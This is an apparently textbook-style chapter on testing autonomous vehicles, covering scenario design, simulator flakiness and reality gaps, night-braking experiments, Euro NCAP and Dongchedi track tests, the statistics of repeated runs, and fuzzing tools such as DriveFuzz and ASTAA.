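A scenario from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) can illustrate the four levels of description. The functional scenario is a one-sentence description of a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. The abstract version states the same events formally enough for a computer to process. The logical version adds ranges for three parameters: when the pedestrian sets off (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.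 A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter.

Fremont and colleagues fixed everything else, partly so that they could repeat the tests on a real track. The pedestrian always walked in a straight line at 1 metre per second. The search space excluded a child running into the road, low sun, dark clothing and a van blocking the view. If one of these stops the car's camera from detecting the pedestrian, testing a million combinations of the three timings won't reveal it.

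The number of possible tests grows quickly with each added parameter. With ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten parameters give 10 billion. Testers therefore have to leave things out, and the omissions are easy to forget once the results are in a table. In one study of simulators, described below, pedestrians only ever stood on the pavement, so none of its thousands of simulations could show a car failing to yield to one. Maps have gaps too. Li and colleagues found only two roundabouts in the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, so random routes will rarely test roundabouts. An easy precaution is to go through the operational design domain line by line and write down which parameter represents each condition, because a condition without a parameter is untested.

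Testers also have to guess what happens between the values they tried. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a hard test yet fail an easier version of it. Testers therefore can't assume that a car which copes with a pedestrian 15 metres away will cope with one at 20 metres.

### How a simulator produces wrong verdicts

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. One that is harder, or just different, creates false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the differences, mostly by making traffic, scenes and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one of the four kinds of measurement that matter here: sensor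 data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. This is weak evidence that simulated test verdicts match real ones, since a simulation that looks more realistic doesn't necessarily produce more accurate verdicts.

Sensor data is a common source of error. Developers usually train perception networks on real photographs and test them on computer-generated images. *Bridging the Gap between Real world and Synthetic Images* (2024) points out that this mismatch alone can lower measured accuracy. A second network can make the generated images look more like photographs, but it may affect the tests in unpredictable ways.

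Simulated traffic causes problems whether or not it reacts to the system under test. A scripted car may drive into that system. Programmers must make a reactive car challenging but possible to escape, a task Li and colleagues consider as complex as designing a safe autopilot.

A simulator advances in time steps, so a tester who checks the gap only once per step can miss a brief violation of a 1-metre rule. In SimFusion's CARLA tests, each step was 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 metres. Some simulators also schedule work by the computer's real clock, so the same test can run differently on a slow machine and a fast one.

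### Tests that change their verdict

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the test nor the system has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system, ran each test ten times, and applied up to four rules: stay in lane, keep clear of vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects, and reach the destination.

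| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests whose verdict changed, depending on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

Flakiness rates differ so much within CARLA that the simulator can't be the whole explanation. Some driving systems probably amplify tiny differences that others absorb. The steadiest setup was also the simplest, so a tester can reduce flakiness by simplifying the setup, but the test then covers less.

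A wide margin in one run does not guarantee the same result in a rerun. It is often reasonable to expect only narrow passes and narrow failures to flip, but in 12 of the 17 combinations of setup and rule, the largest change between reruns covered the entire range of scores.

Testers who discard flaky tests risk missing real weaknesses. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, for instance, found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and removed them. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. In the remaining 28, each run looked like ordinary driving, so a crash may well be a real weakness, as when a car narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next.

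In the BeamNG setup, running each test ten times and keeping the worst result found 669 lane-keeping failures, compared with 240 when each test ran once. This shows how much the result of a single run depends on chance, but not that reruns are the best use of computing time, since they took ten times as many simulations. The fraction of runs that failed is more informative than whether a test failed at least once in ten runs, because a test that fails 10% of the time will fail at least once in 65% of such batches.

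Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tried to isolate the simulator's contribution to test flakiness. They froze the weights of an end-to-end driving network, controlled its randomness, and ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The number of violations varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). In one, where the car met another car at a four-way stop, it passed safely in some runs and in others collided, got stuck, or got stuck and then caused several collisions. In another, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier every time, but CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions.

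This measure is stricter than a change of verdict because having one collision in one run and two in the next also counts as a difference. Osikowicz and colleagues also used an old version of CARLA, and newer versions are claimed to be more repeatable. They found no flaky scenarios among 200 in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, but those scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving system. Likely causes of flakiness in CARLA include tasks that finish in a varying order, rounding errors that grow, and a game engine designed for fast graphics.

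They advise running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main tests, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Ten identical results are still weak evidence that a test is consistent, because a test that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of passing ten times in a row. To save time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are flaky. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 82% to 96% on three setups, so testers could reserve most reruns for the tests that the classifiers flag.

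*SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones, like cars, behave differently from one simulated run to the next and between simulation and reality.

Flakiness also undermines metamorphic testing. If a car steers differently when a tester adds rain, the rain may not be the cause. To find out, the tester has to run the scenario several times with rain and several times without it.

### Comparing simulation with reality

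The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. Fremont and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They recorded the site with cameras and lidar, built a detailed digital copy, and used it to find safe and unsafe versions of their hesitant-pedestrian scenario. Then they repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These rates come from one scenario and from cases the researchers picked, so they don't describe simulators in general.

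Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco looked for the cause of such differences. They tested two driving systems for a small car on indoor tracks with obstacles, in four settings: entirely in simulation; with a real car that received simulated sensor data (vehicle-in-the-loop); in mixed reality, where software draws virtual objects into the real sensor data; and entirely in the real world. One system was an end-to-end network that used a camera, and the other was modular and used a depth sensor. Neither failed in any setting on an easy track, but the other results were less reassuring.

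| Test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator's results were sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic, so no single correction would have fixed them. For the end-to-end system, they were wrong every time on the two harder tests. Putting a real car in the loop helped little, because the network had been trained on real images but still received simulated ones.

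The researchers tested whether the sensors were the cause by giving the modular system the true positions of the obstacles at the bend. The system then passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. This is good evidence that perception caused the missed failures, at least on this car. The samples are small, and we can learn little from a toy-sized car at walking pace about tyres at motorway speed, where the simulated physics may matter much more.

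Paired tests like these are also the natural evidence when a regulator asks whether a simulator is credible. There is less agreement on how to turn them into a numerical claim about safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of formal reasoning about how far simulated and real outcomes agree, and describes it as a first step.

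### Using more than one simulator

When real tests are too expensive, testers can compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method called digital siblings, which searches for failures in two simulators and prioritizes those that appear in both. This should filter out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but not those caused by errors that both share, such as images that are too clean.

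SimFusion saves time by combining a fast simulator with a slow one. For Autoware Mini, a small self-driving software package, the slow simulator was CARLA, with simulated lidar and detailed physics. The fast one gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used a simple model of the car's motion. For FrenetiX, a motion planner, the two simulators were BeamNG and CommonRoad.

The method first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether their verdicts match. It then trains a classifier to predict a match from a scenario's parameters. During the main search, each new scenario runs in the simulator that needs less compute if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and in the other simulator if not.

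Across 592 scenarios, the fast and slow simulators agreed 62.3% of the time for one driving system and 78.5% for the other. The fast simulator reported 11% and 25% of the failures found in the slow one, and fewer than a tenth of the fast simulator's failures also occurred in the slow one. These figures imply that the driving systems passed roughly 85% and 93% of the scenarios in the slow simulator, so a program that always answered "pass" would have agreed with it more often than the fast simulator did.

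The combination still worked well. The table shows the average number of failures that the slow simulator confirmed per search, with the same time limit for every method. The "learned predictor" estimates a test's score and skips the simulation when its uncertainty is low.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Expensive only | Learned predictor | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
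| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, but their own comparison suggests that it explains only part of the gain. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was just 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Random choice would therefore still have beaten the more computationally demanding simulator alone by a wide margin in two of the three scenarios.

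Relying on the low-fidelity simulator also means missing some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed there in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane change. That is acceptable for a tool that looks for bugs, but testers shouldn't count low-fidelity passes as evidence of safety.

SimFusion also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini, compared with three hours for each pedestrian search. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds with the slower simulator alone. SimFusion therefore suits teams that search the same scenario repeatedly, provided that software updates don't make the classifier out of date. Its failures are confirmed only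 in another simulator, so the important ones still need a test with a real vehicle.

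## Planned experiments and track tests

A planned experiment tests a specific claim about how a system behaves, such as "this car brakes later for pedestrians in dark clothing". The tester chooses how to measure braking, runs the test several times with each outfit while keeping everything else the same, and compares the results. If braking differs more between outfits than between identical runs, the clothing is probably the cause. Ordinary road driving rarely gives such a clear answer, because the light, the traffic and the pedestrians all change at once.

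### An experiment on braking at night

Emergency braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) investigated what would help by driving three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips placed to show a walker's movement, or white. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux. The researchers tested all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting with low beams. They also tested high beams with black clothing and no road lighting.

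The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. With black clothing and no road lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. Only the headlights changed, so they caused the difference. The clothing results were less intuitive, as neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips.

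Crossing the two factors also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. For example, more road lighting helped the Mazda when the dummy wore black, but testing only that outfit wouldn't have shown whether lighting also helped with the others.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the car was at fault. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle, and finding out which would require internal logs or separate tests of the parts. The samples were also small. The Forester stopped in all but one trial, which was 2% of its total. That implies about 50 trials, or roughly four per condition.

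The Honda had previously earned an "advanced" rating in the standard night test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the dummies in that test always wear black shirts and blue trousers. The good rating didn't carry over to the new conditions, but clothing may not explain the whole difference, because the standard test also includes a child dummy.

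### Studying a driving network like a mind

In 2020, researchers proposed studying driving networks the way experimental psychologists study the mind. Because psychologists can't read a person's decision rules from the brain, they show people carefully chosen stimuli, record the responses, propose a simple model, and test its predictions.

The researchers illustrate this with memory. People who briefly see a row of items can repeat about five to seven of them, so twelve separate digits are too many. The same digits are much easier to remember in four groups of three. This suggests that memory has a small store that holds groups rather than single digits. The model predicts that five ordinary words are easier to remember as a password than 12 random characters.

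For a car, the tester would present signs, lane markings and road users with different amounts hidden, and record the steering and braking. Suppose the car brakes whenever at least 40% of a pedestrian is visible behind a parked van. The simplest model is a 40% threshold, which predicts that the car will also brake for a half-hidden pedestrian behind a hedge or a bus shelter. If it brakes at the hedge but not at the shelter, the model is wrong, because braking depends on more than how much of the pedestrian is visible.

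The proposal includes no experiments on driving networks and leaves testing the method to future research. The method may be less useful for networks than similar methods are in psychology. Human brains have a common design, so results from one group of people usually apply at least partly to others, while two networks can learn quite different rules. An update can also remove an ability, so the model applies to only one version of the software. The tester also chooses the variables and could miss one that matters, because a network may respond very differently to two scenes that look the same to a person.

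A behavioural model can probably predict typical behaviour close to the conditions tested, such as how much earlier a car brakes in good light. Even there it can be wrong, since Li and colleagues found autopilots that passed a hard test but failed an easier version of it. It predicts rare failures and hidden triggers poorly, because the tester may never have provoked them while building the model. A good way to check the model is to write down its predictions for new situations before testing them, then count how many were right.

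The same proposal includes deliberate attempts to provoke errors and two kinds of road trial. In one, the system runs silently while a human drives, and in the other it drives under supervision.

### Choosing combinations

Kidd and Spivey could test every combination of clothing and lighting because they had only two factors. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At five minutes per run, testing them all would take about ten years of continuous work.

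Pairwise testing reduces this by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one run. With three factors at two levels, there are eight combinations, but four runs are enough:

| Run | Clothing | Road lighting | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Off | Low |
| 2 | Black | On | High |
| 3 | White | Off | High |
| 4 | White | On | Low |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. Ten factors at four levels give 45 pairs of factors with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 in total. Each run covers 45 of them, so at least 16 runs are necessary. Practical designs take a few dozen runs because some pairs occur in more than one run. Software can generate these designs, and Ebert and Weyrich list AETG as one such tool.

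Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three factors take particular values. The table above has no run with white clothing, no road lighting and low beams, so a car that fails only in that combination would pass all four runs. Ten factors at four levels give 7,680 combinations of three values. Each run covers 120 of them, so thirty runs cover at most 3,600, less than half.

A pairwise design also does not test values between the chosen levels, or factors that nobody thought to include. Ebert and Weyrich list dependence on human knowledge as a weakness of experiments, and choosing better combinations does not remove it. When a run fails, the tester still has to find the cause, usually by repeating the run and changing one factor at a time. The failure may also have been due to chance, since each combination typically runs only once.

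### On the test track

Track tests use targets that a car can hit without hurting anyone. Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that rates new cars, specifies a car-shaped target and an adult pedestrian dummy with moving limbs in its protocol *Vehicle Assistance* (2026). Both follow international standards, so different laboratories can use equivalent targets.

A low robotic platform carries the car target and times its movements to match the approaching test car. Humanetics' *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020) summarizes a cut-in test in which the test car travels at 120 km/h and a target travelling at 70 km/h moves into its lane when the two are 1.5 seconds from colliding, about 21 metres apart. The crew records whether the car hits the target and, if so, at what speed. The robots can repeat the manoeuvre for the next car, which would be very hard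 for human drivers.

The tester must also decide how good a result has to be. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, the driverless taxi company, compares its automated driving system with NIEON, a reference driver model whose response times come from human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Waymo counts both collisions and those that cause injury, and sets a stricter standard for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than with vehicles.

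Waymo can be criticized for setting the pass mark for its own product. According to the paper, the response times reflect a minimum level of acceptable risk, but outsiders would need the exact settings, and the reasons for them, to judge whether that level is strict enough. The tests also cover only conflicts that someone else starts, so they can't measure how often Waymo's cars create dangerous situations themselves.

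Consumer ratings can be hard to interpret because one grade can combine several qualities. In June 2025, Euro NCAP gave both the Tesla Model S and the MG ZS a "Moderate" grade for assisted driving. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) lists scores of 94% for the Tesla and 62% for the MG in Safety Backup, which includes avoiding collisions. The Tesla scored only 30% for Assistance Competence, partly because its steering resisted the driver and partly because Euro NCAP considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. A name doesn't change how a car drives, but Euro NCAP argues that assisted driving is safe only if drivers understand their own role, which is reasonable for a product that needs supervision. The separate scores are still a better guide than the overall grade to how well a car avoids collisions.

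### The Dongchedi test

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a much larger comparison, with 36 cars and 15 staged accident scenarios. It tested driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but, unlike ADSs, need a human to supervise them. In one motorway scenario, the car ahead swerved away, revealing a stopped car. In others, a truck stuck out into the lane beside roadworks at night, or a model boar crossed the road.

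Dongchedi ran its tests on a closed section of public motorway. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) explains that some carmakers restrict certain functions to public roads, so a private track might not have shown what the systems could do.

Most cars did badly. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%), and that none passed every scenario. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best on the motorway, with five passes out of six each. Although they have the same systems, they failed different scenarios, with the Model X driving into the roadworks and the Model 3 hitting the boar.

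Critics said that Dongchedi used different speeds and following distances for different models. At 100 km/h, an extra 10 metres gives a car another 0.36 seconds before it reaches a stationary obstacle. According to Bridging News, Dongchedi maintained that the conditions were standardized. Some variation may be legitimate, since assistance systems can choose their own following distance, and Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars followed too closely. If testers set the same gap for every car, the test would not show which systems make that mistake. The best solution would be to publish the speed and distance for every run.

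Others suspected human interference or blocked sensors, or called the scenarios too extreme. Testing rare scenarios is a fair way to look for weaknesses, but a 24% pass rate in them doesn't measure how often these cars would crash on an ordinary journey. Dongchedi said the results applied only to the scenarios tested and that it had not meant to rank brands, but many viewers ranked them anyway. An executive at Voyah, a carmaker that did not take part, called for mandatory national standards, and China approved one for driver assistance in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

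The test may be most useful for the hypothesis it suggests. Electrek noticed that many cars swerved before braking, even with another vehicle alongside, and lost time they could have used to slow down. A planned experiment could check whether the cars account for the adjacent vehicle by running the stopped-car scenario ten times with the next lane empty and ten times with it occupied. If the cars swerve equally often in both, their planning software probably gives too little weight to what is beside them, or their sensors aren't detecting it.

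### What a clean run is worth

The most serious weakness of the Dongchedi test is that each car got only one attempt at each scenario. A short calculation shows how much evidence a single pass provides.

Suppose a car fails a scenario with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, set this chance to 5%:

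(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, 0.05^(1/5) is about 0.55, so p is about 0.45. A car that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing five times in a row. Five clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
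| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When there are many runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation. These figures are upper limits, so a car with five clean runs may have a failure rate far below 45%, but five runs are too few to show that.

A single failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate, since it rules out only rates below 5% at the same confidence level. If two cars both fail a scenario half the time, one attempt each will give them different results half the time. The two Teslas may therefore have been equally good, and Electrek also suspected that a repeat could reverse some results. The totals are more informative than the individual results, because bad luck is not a plausible explanation for 139 failures in 183 motorway runs.

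Better evidence about each car would take many more runs than the 416 Dongchedi made. Putting 36 cars through six scenarios and 26 cars through nine, with each car repeating each scenario 59 times, would take 26,550. Simulation can supply that many, but its results may not match reality.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the runs are independent. Fifty-nine runs on one dry afternoon share the same sun, road surface and dummy, so they provide little evidence about a wet evening.

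### Systems tuned to the test

Published test conditions make results comparable, but carmakers can tune their systems to those conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP looked for this problem. Researchers took a standard test with a crossing pedestrian and made small changes, such as adding a parked car, putting traffic cones by the road, changing the pedestrian's clothes or making the test car weave slightly. Some systems that scored well in the standard test intervened much less after changes as minor as adding cones. Varying the target's speed, direction or starting position generally caused more problems than varying the scenery.

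This research was exploratory. Its published overview covers only four unnamed cars and gives no exact failure counts, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Euro NCAP widened its tests in 2026. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes went from four test cases to eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions. Carmakers must predict how their cars will perform under variations in the target's movement. Euro NCAP then checks a random selection of tests, with one randomly chosen variation per scenario. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that variation. Tuning a system to a few exact speeds now helps less, although carmakers can still tune it to the published list of variations.

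Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the variations count for only about 10% of the score in the relevant categories, so a car can still get a good rating without handling them well. They also admit that the assessment isn't fully independent for rain, sun glare and most other conditions that affect perception, because Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmakers' own data for these. They describe both as compromises for the first stage, with another update planned for 2029.

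Euro NCAP also encourages carmakers to check the set-up of their cars before testing, according to its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). This prevents a badly adjusted sensor from spoiling the result, but a customer's car may not get the same attention. To find out how much the preparation matters, a tester could buy an ordinary car, repeat the tests without telling the manufacturer, and include scenarios that aren't on the published list.

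## Fuzzing: mutating inputs and scenarios to provoke failures

Planned experiments cover the conditions that somebody chose to test. Fuzzing leaves most of that choice to a program, which makes many small, partly random changes to an input and checks each result for a failure. The input can range from one number in a message between two modules to a whole traffic scene with cars, pedestrians and weather. Corrupted numbers mostly reveal programming errors, while altered traffic scenes can also reveal bad driving.

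### The fuzzing loop

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer that tests complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator without using their code. Its loop has the same steps as those of most other fuzzers.

Fuzzing begins with a seed, a working test for the fuzzer to change. DriveFuzz's seeds are routes between two random points on a map, and the researchers used 40 of them. The fuzzer then mutates the seed. In each cycle, DriveFuzz adds a car, a pedestrian or a slippery patch of road, then tries several variations of the new object or the weather. The added cars may obey the traffic rules, perform set manoeuvres, drive blindly in a straight line or stand still.

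A validity check rejects scenes that could not happen. Objects must start a few metres apart, and DriveFuzz caps the speed of other road users, for example at 20 mph for cars and 6 mph for pedestrians. These limits prevent many unavoidable crashes, but they also exclude some real dangers. DriveFuzz can't generate a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and steps out at the last moment.

The simulator then runs the scenario while the oracle checks every frame for collisions, speeding, lane violations, red lights and unexplained stops of more than a minute. If the oracle finds a failure, DriveFuzz saves the run. If not, it calculates a feedback score:

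score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

A, B and T count the frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. O counts the frames in which the car turns more sharply than it is steered, and U counts those in which it turns less sharply. The shortest distance to another road user is d, and c is a weight that the tester sets. DriveFuzz uses the variation with the lowest score as the starting point for the next cycle, which adds another object. The scene gets harder until something fails or DriveFuzz stops testing that seed.

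The weights affect which failures the fuzzer finds. At 20 frames a second, half a second of hard braking subtracts 10 points, while passing half a metre from a pedestrian subtracts only 2 if c is 1. With these settings, the fuzzer prioritises a scene where the car braked hard for a pedestrian over one where it passed close to a pedestrian without reacting.

The last step is triage, in which people work out which failures are real and which share a cause. Kim and colleagues replayed each recording and checked whether the sensors, perception, planner and controller had each worked correctly. Unlike the search, this required some access to the system's internals.

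### One seed, three mutations

Suppose the car under test is approaching a junction at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and is 60 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's. The other car, which has priority, is 80 metres from that point and also travelling at 10 m/s. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mutation that adds 1 m/s to another car's speed until that car reaches the shared point. The first two mutations below copy it, and the third adds a slippery patch, as DriveFuzz does.

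| Version | Change | Car under test arrives | Other car arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | None | 6.0 s | 8.0 s | Crosses 2 s ahead |
| Mutation 1 | Other car at 11 m/s | 6.0 s | 7.3 s | Crosses 1.3 s ahead |
| Mutation 2 | Other car at 12 m/s | Stops short | 6.7 s | Brakes and gives way |
| Mutation 3 | Slippery road before the junction | 6.4 s | 6.7 s | Slides into the other car's path |

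In the second mutation, the car under test detects that the gap is too small and starts braking 12 metres before the crossing point. On a dry road it slows at 8 m/s² and stops within about 6 metres. On the slippery patch it slows at only 3 m/s² and needs almost 17 metres to stop, so it enters the junction at 19 km/h.

The slippery patch would have been harmless in the original seed, where the car never braked. The fuzzer found the crash because it kept the version with the faster car and then changed that version. Testers must decide during triage whether the crash is a fault. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing a car with priority, but DriveFuzz's slippery patches are invisible, so the car under test may have had no way to detect the ice.

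### Corrupting the messages inside a robot

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte et al., 2018) describes how a Carnegie Mellon University team fuzzed the messages that a machine's modules send each other. Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, an autonomous helicopter's motion planner and the planning system of an unmanned naval vessel.

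Their tool, ASTAA, intercepts live messages and replaces selected values. A typical instruction would be "between seconds 12 and 15, replace the speed in every wheel-sensor message with NaN". NaN ("not a number") is the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. ASTAA takes its bad values from a dictionary that the researchers built up over years. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016), a set of slides on the same project, lists failures caused by infinite values, arrays of the wrong size, out-of-date data and clocks that jumped or ran backwards.

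Changing live messages works better than sending invented ones, for two reasons. A robot's next sensor reading depends on what it has just done, so it can operate only if the normal messages keep flowing. Many faults also appear only when the robot is in a particular state. Of the 133 bugs the researchers could classify, 74 needed other messages before or after the bad value, either to get the robot into the right state or to let the effect show.

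One robot had a check that amounted to "if speed is greater than the limit, slow down". Any such comparison with NaN is false, so when the speed reading became NaN, the robot kept accelerating. Writing the check the other way round ("unless speed is at or below the limit, slow down") would have prevented this. Another vehicle ignored its speed limit in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

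Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. One bad value in one field could trigger 42% of them. About 69% caused a crash or a freeze, which is easy to detect, but that share partly reflects what the testers could check. In one system that had written safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without any crash or freeze.

Koopman and Wagner report that robustness testing commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed. This is plausible, because sensors rarely send NaN in normal operation. But the claim is based on experience rather than measurement, and Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't support a comparison with traditional testing. Most of the systems they tested were also prototypes, so finished products may have fewer of these bugs.

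Developers sometimes object that the bad values would never occur. In one case, the developers of a robot arm dismissed a bug report for this reason, then triggered the bug by accident a few weeks later and seriously damaged an expensive tool on the end of the arm. The fixes are often simple. Checks on individual values would have prevented 58 of the bugs, and checks that related values agree would have prevented another 40.

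Sensor data can be fuzzed too. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) added false lidar points to the data reaching Autoware, an open-source driving system. Points at the edge of the lane, about 30 metres ahead, caused no unsafe change. Points in the middle of the road made the car plan to slow down, and points close in front made it stop and stay there. A car should brake for something that looks like a wall, though Roberts and colleagues call this response a vulnerability. It would be more useful to know how few points are enough to stop the car, and whether rain or dust can produce that many. The demonstration used one driving scenario and no statistics, so it shows that the tool works but provides little evidence of how robust Autoware is.

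### The first scenario fuzzers

Fuzzing of whole traffic scenes became popular with AV-Fuzzer in 2020. It varies the speeds and lane changes of two other cars and favours runs in which they come close to the car under test. It found five kinds of crash, such as hitting a car that cuts in.

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes AutoFuzz, which uses the simulator's own input rules to produce valid scenes and a neural network to pick promising ones. It found hundreds of distinct traffic violations in four driving controllers. The researchers then used some of these violations to improve a learned controller's performance in similar cases.

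DriveFuzz added pedestrians, weather, slippery roads and more kinds of failure. It found 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in CARLA's built-in driver and three in CARLA itself. The built-in driver treated stop signs as red lights and waited forever for them to turn green. In one Autoware bug, the perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car and the planning module also ignored the car's size, so the bumper could hit a stationary obstacle during a turn. In the researchers' test, this happened only when the obstacle stood within one 66-centimetre stretch of road, which a tester placing it by hand could easily have missed.

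Kim and colleagues conclude from AV-Fuzzer's design and source code that it would have missed 26 of the 34 bugs. This analysis is good evidence that AV-Fuzzer can't find bugs involving, say, slippery roads, but weaker evidence about which tool finds more failures in practice.

### Newer ways to guide the search

Many scenario fuzzers reward runs in which two vehicles almost touch, which can trap the search. Chen and colleagues plotted 100 consecutive AV-Fuzzer runs and found that most collisions were of the same type. Their alternative first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other. If that time is limited to one second, the junction example becomes a conflict at the second mutation. Once the fuzzer has a scene with many conflicts, a second stage tries to turn each into a collision.

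On a straight road, this method found up to 12 types of collision in a single run with Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. AV-Fuzzer found six and a newer tool, MOSAT, found 10. The new method's total is only 20% more than MOSAT's, although Chen and colleagues describe it as double the diversity of existing tools. When the tests were not limited to straight roads, their method found 14 types and another tool, Legend, found 11.

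Foresee uses recorded positions and speeds to find near misses in runs that ended safely, then reruns a short stretch around each one with the nearest road user slightly changed. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) reports 34,416 simulations in CARLA. Foresee exposed 128.7% more failures than a version that picked moments at random and 38.1% more than SelfOracle, an earlier failure predictor. The absolute differences are smaller, because Foresee's best result was only 6.74% additional failures, which implies about 4.9% for SelfOracle and 2.9% for random choice. Adding Foresee to DriveFuzz increased the number of failures by up to 94%, so the two seem to find different failures.

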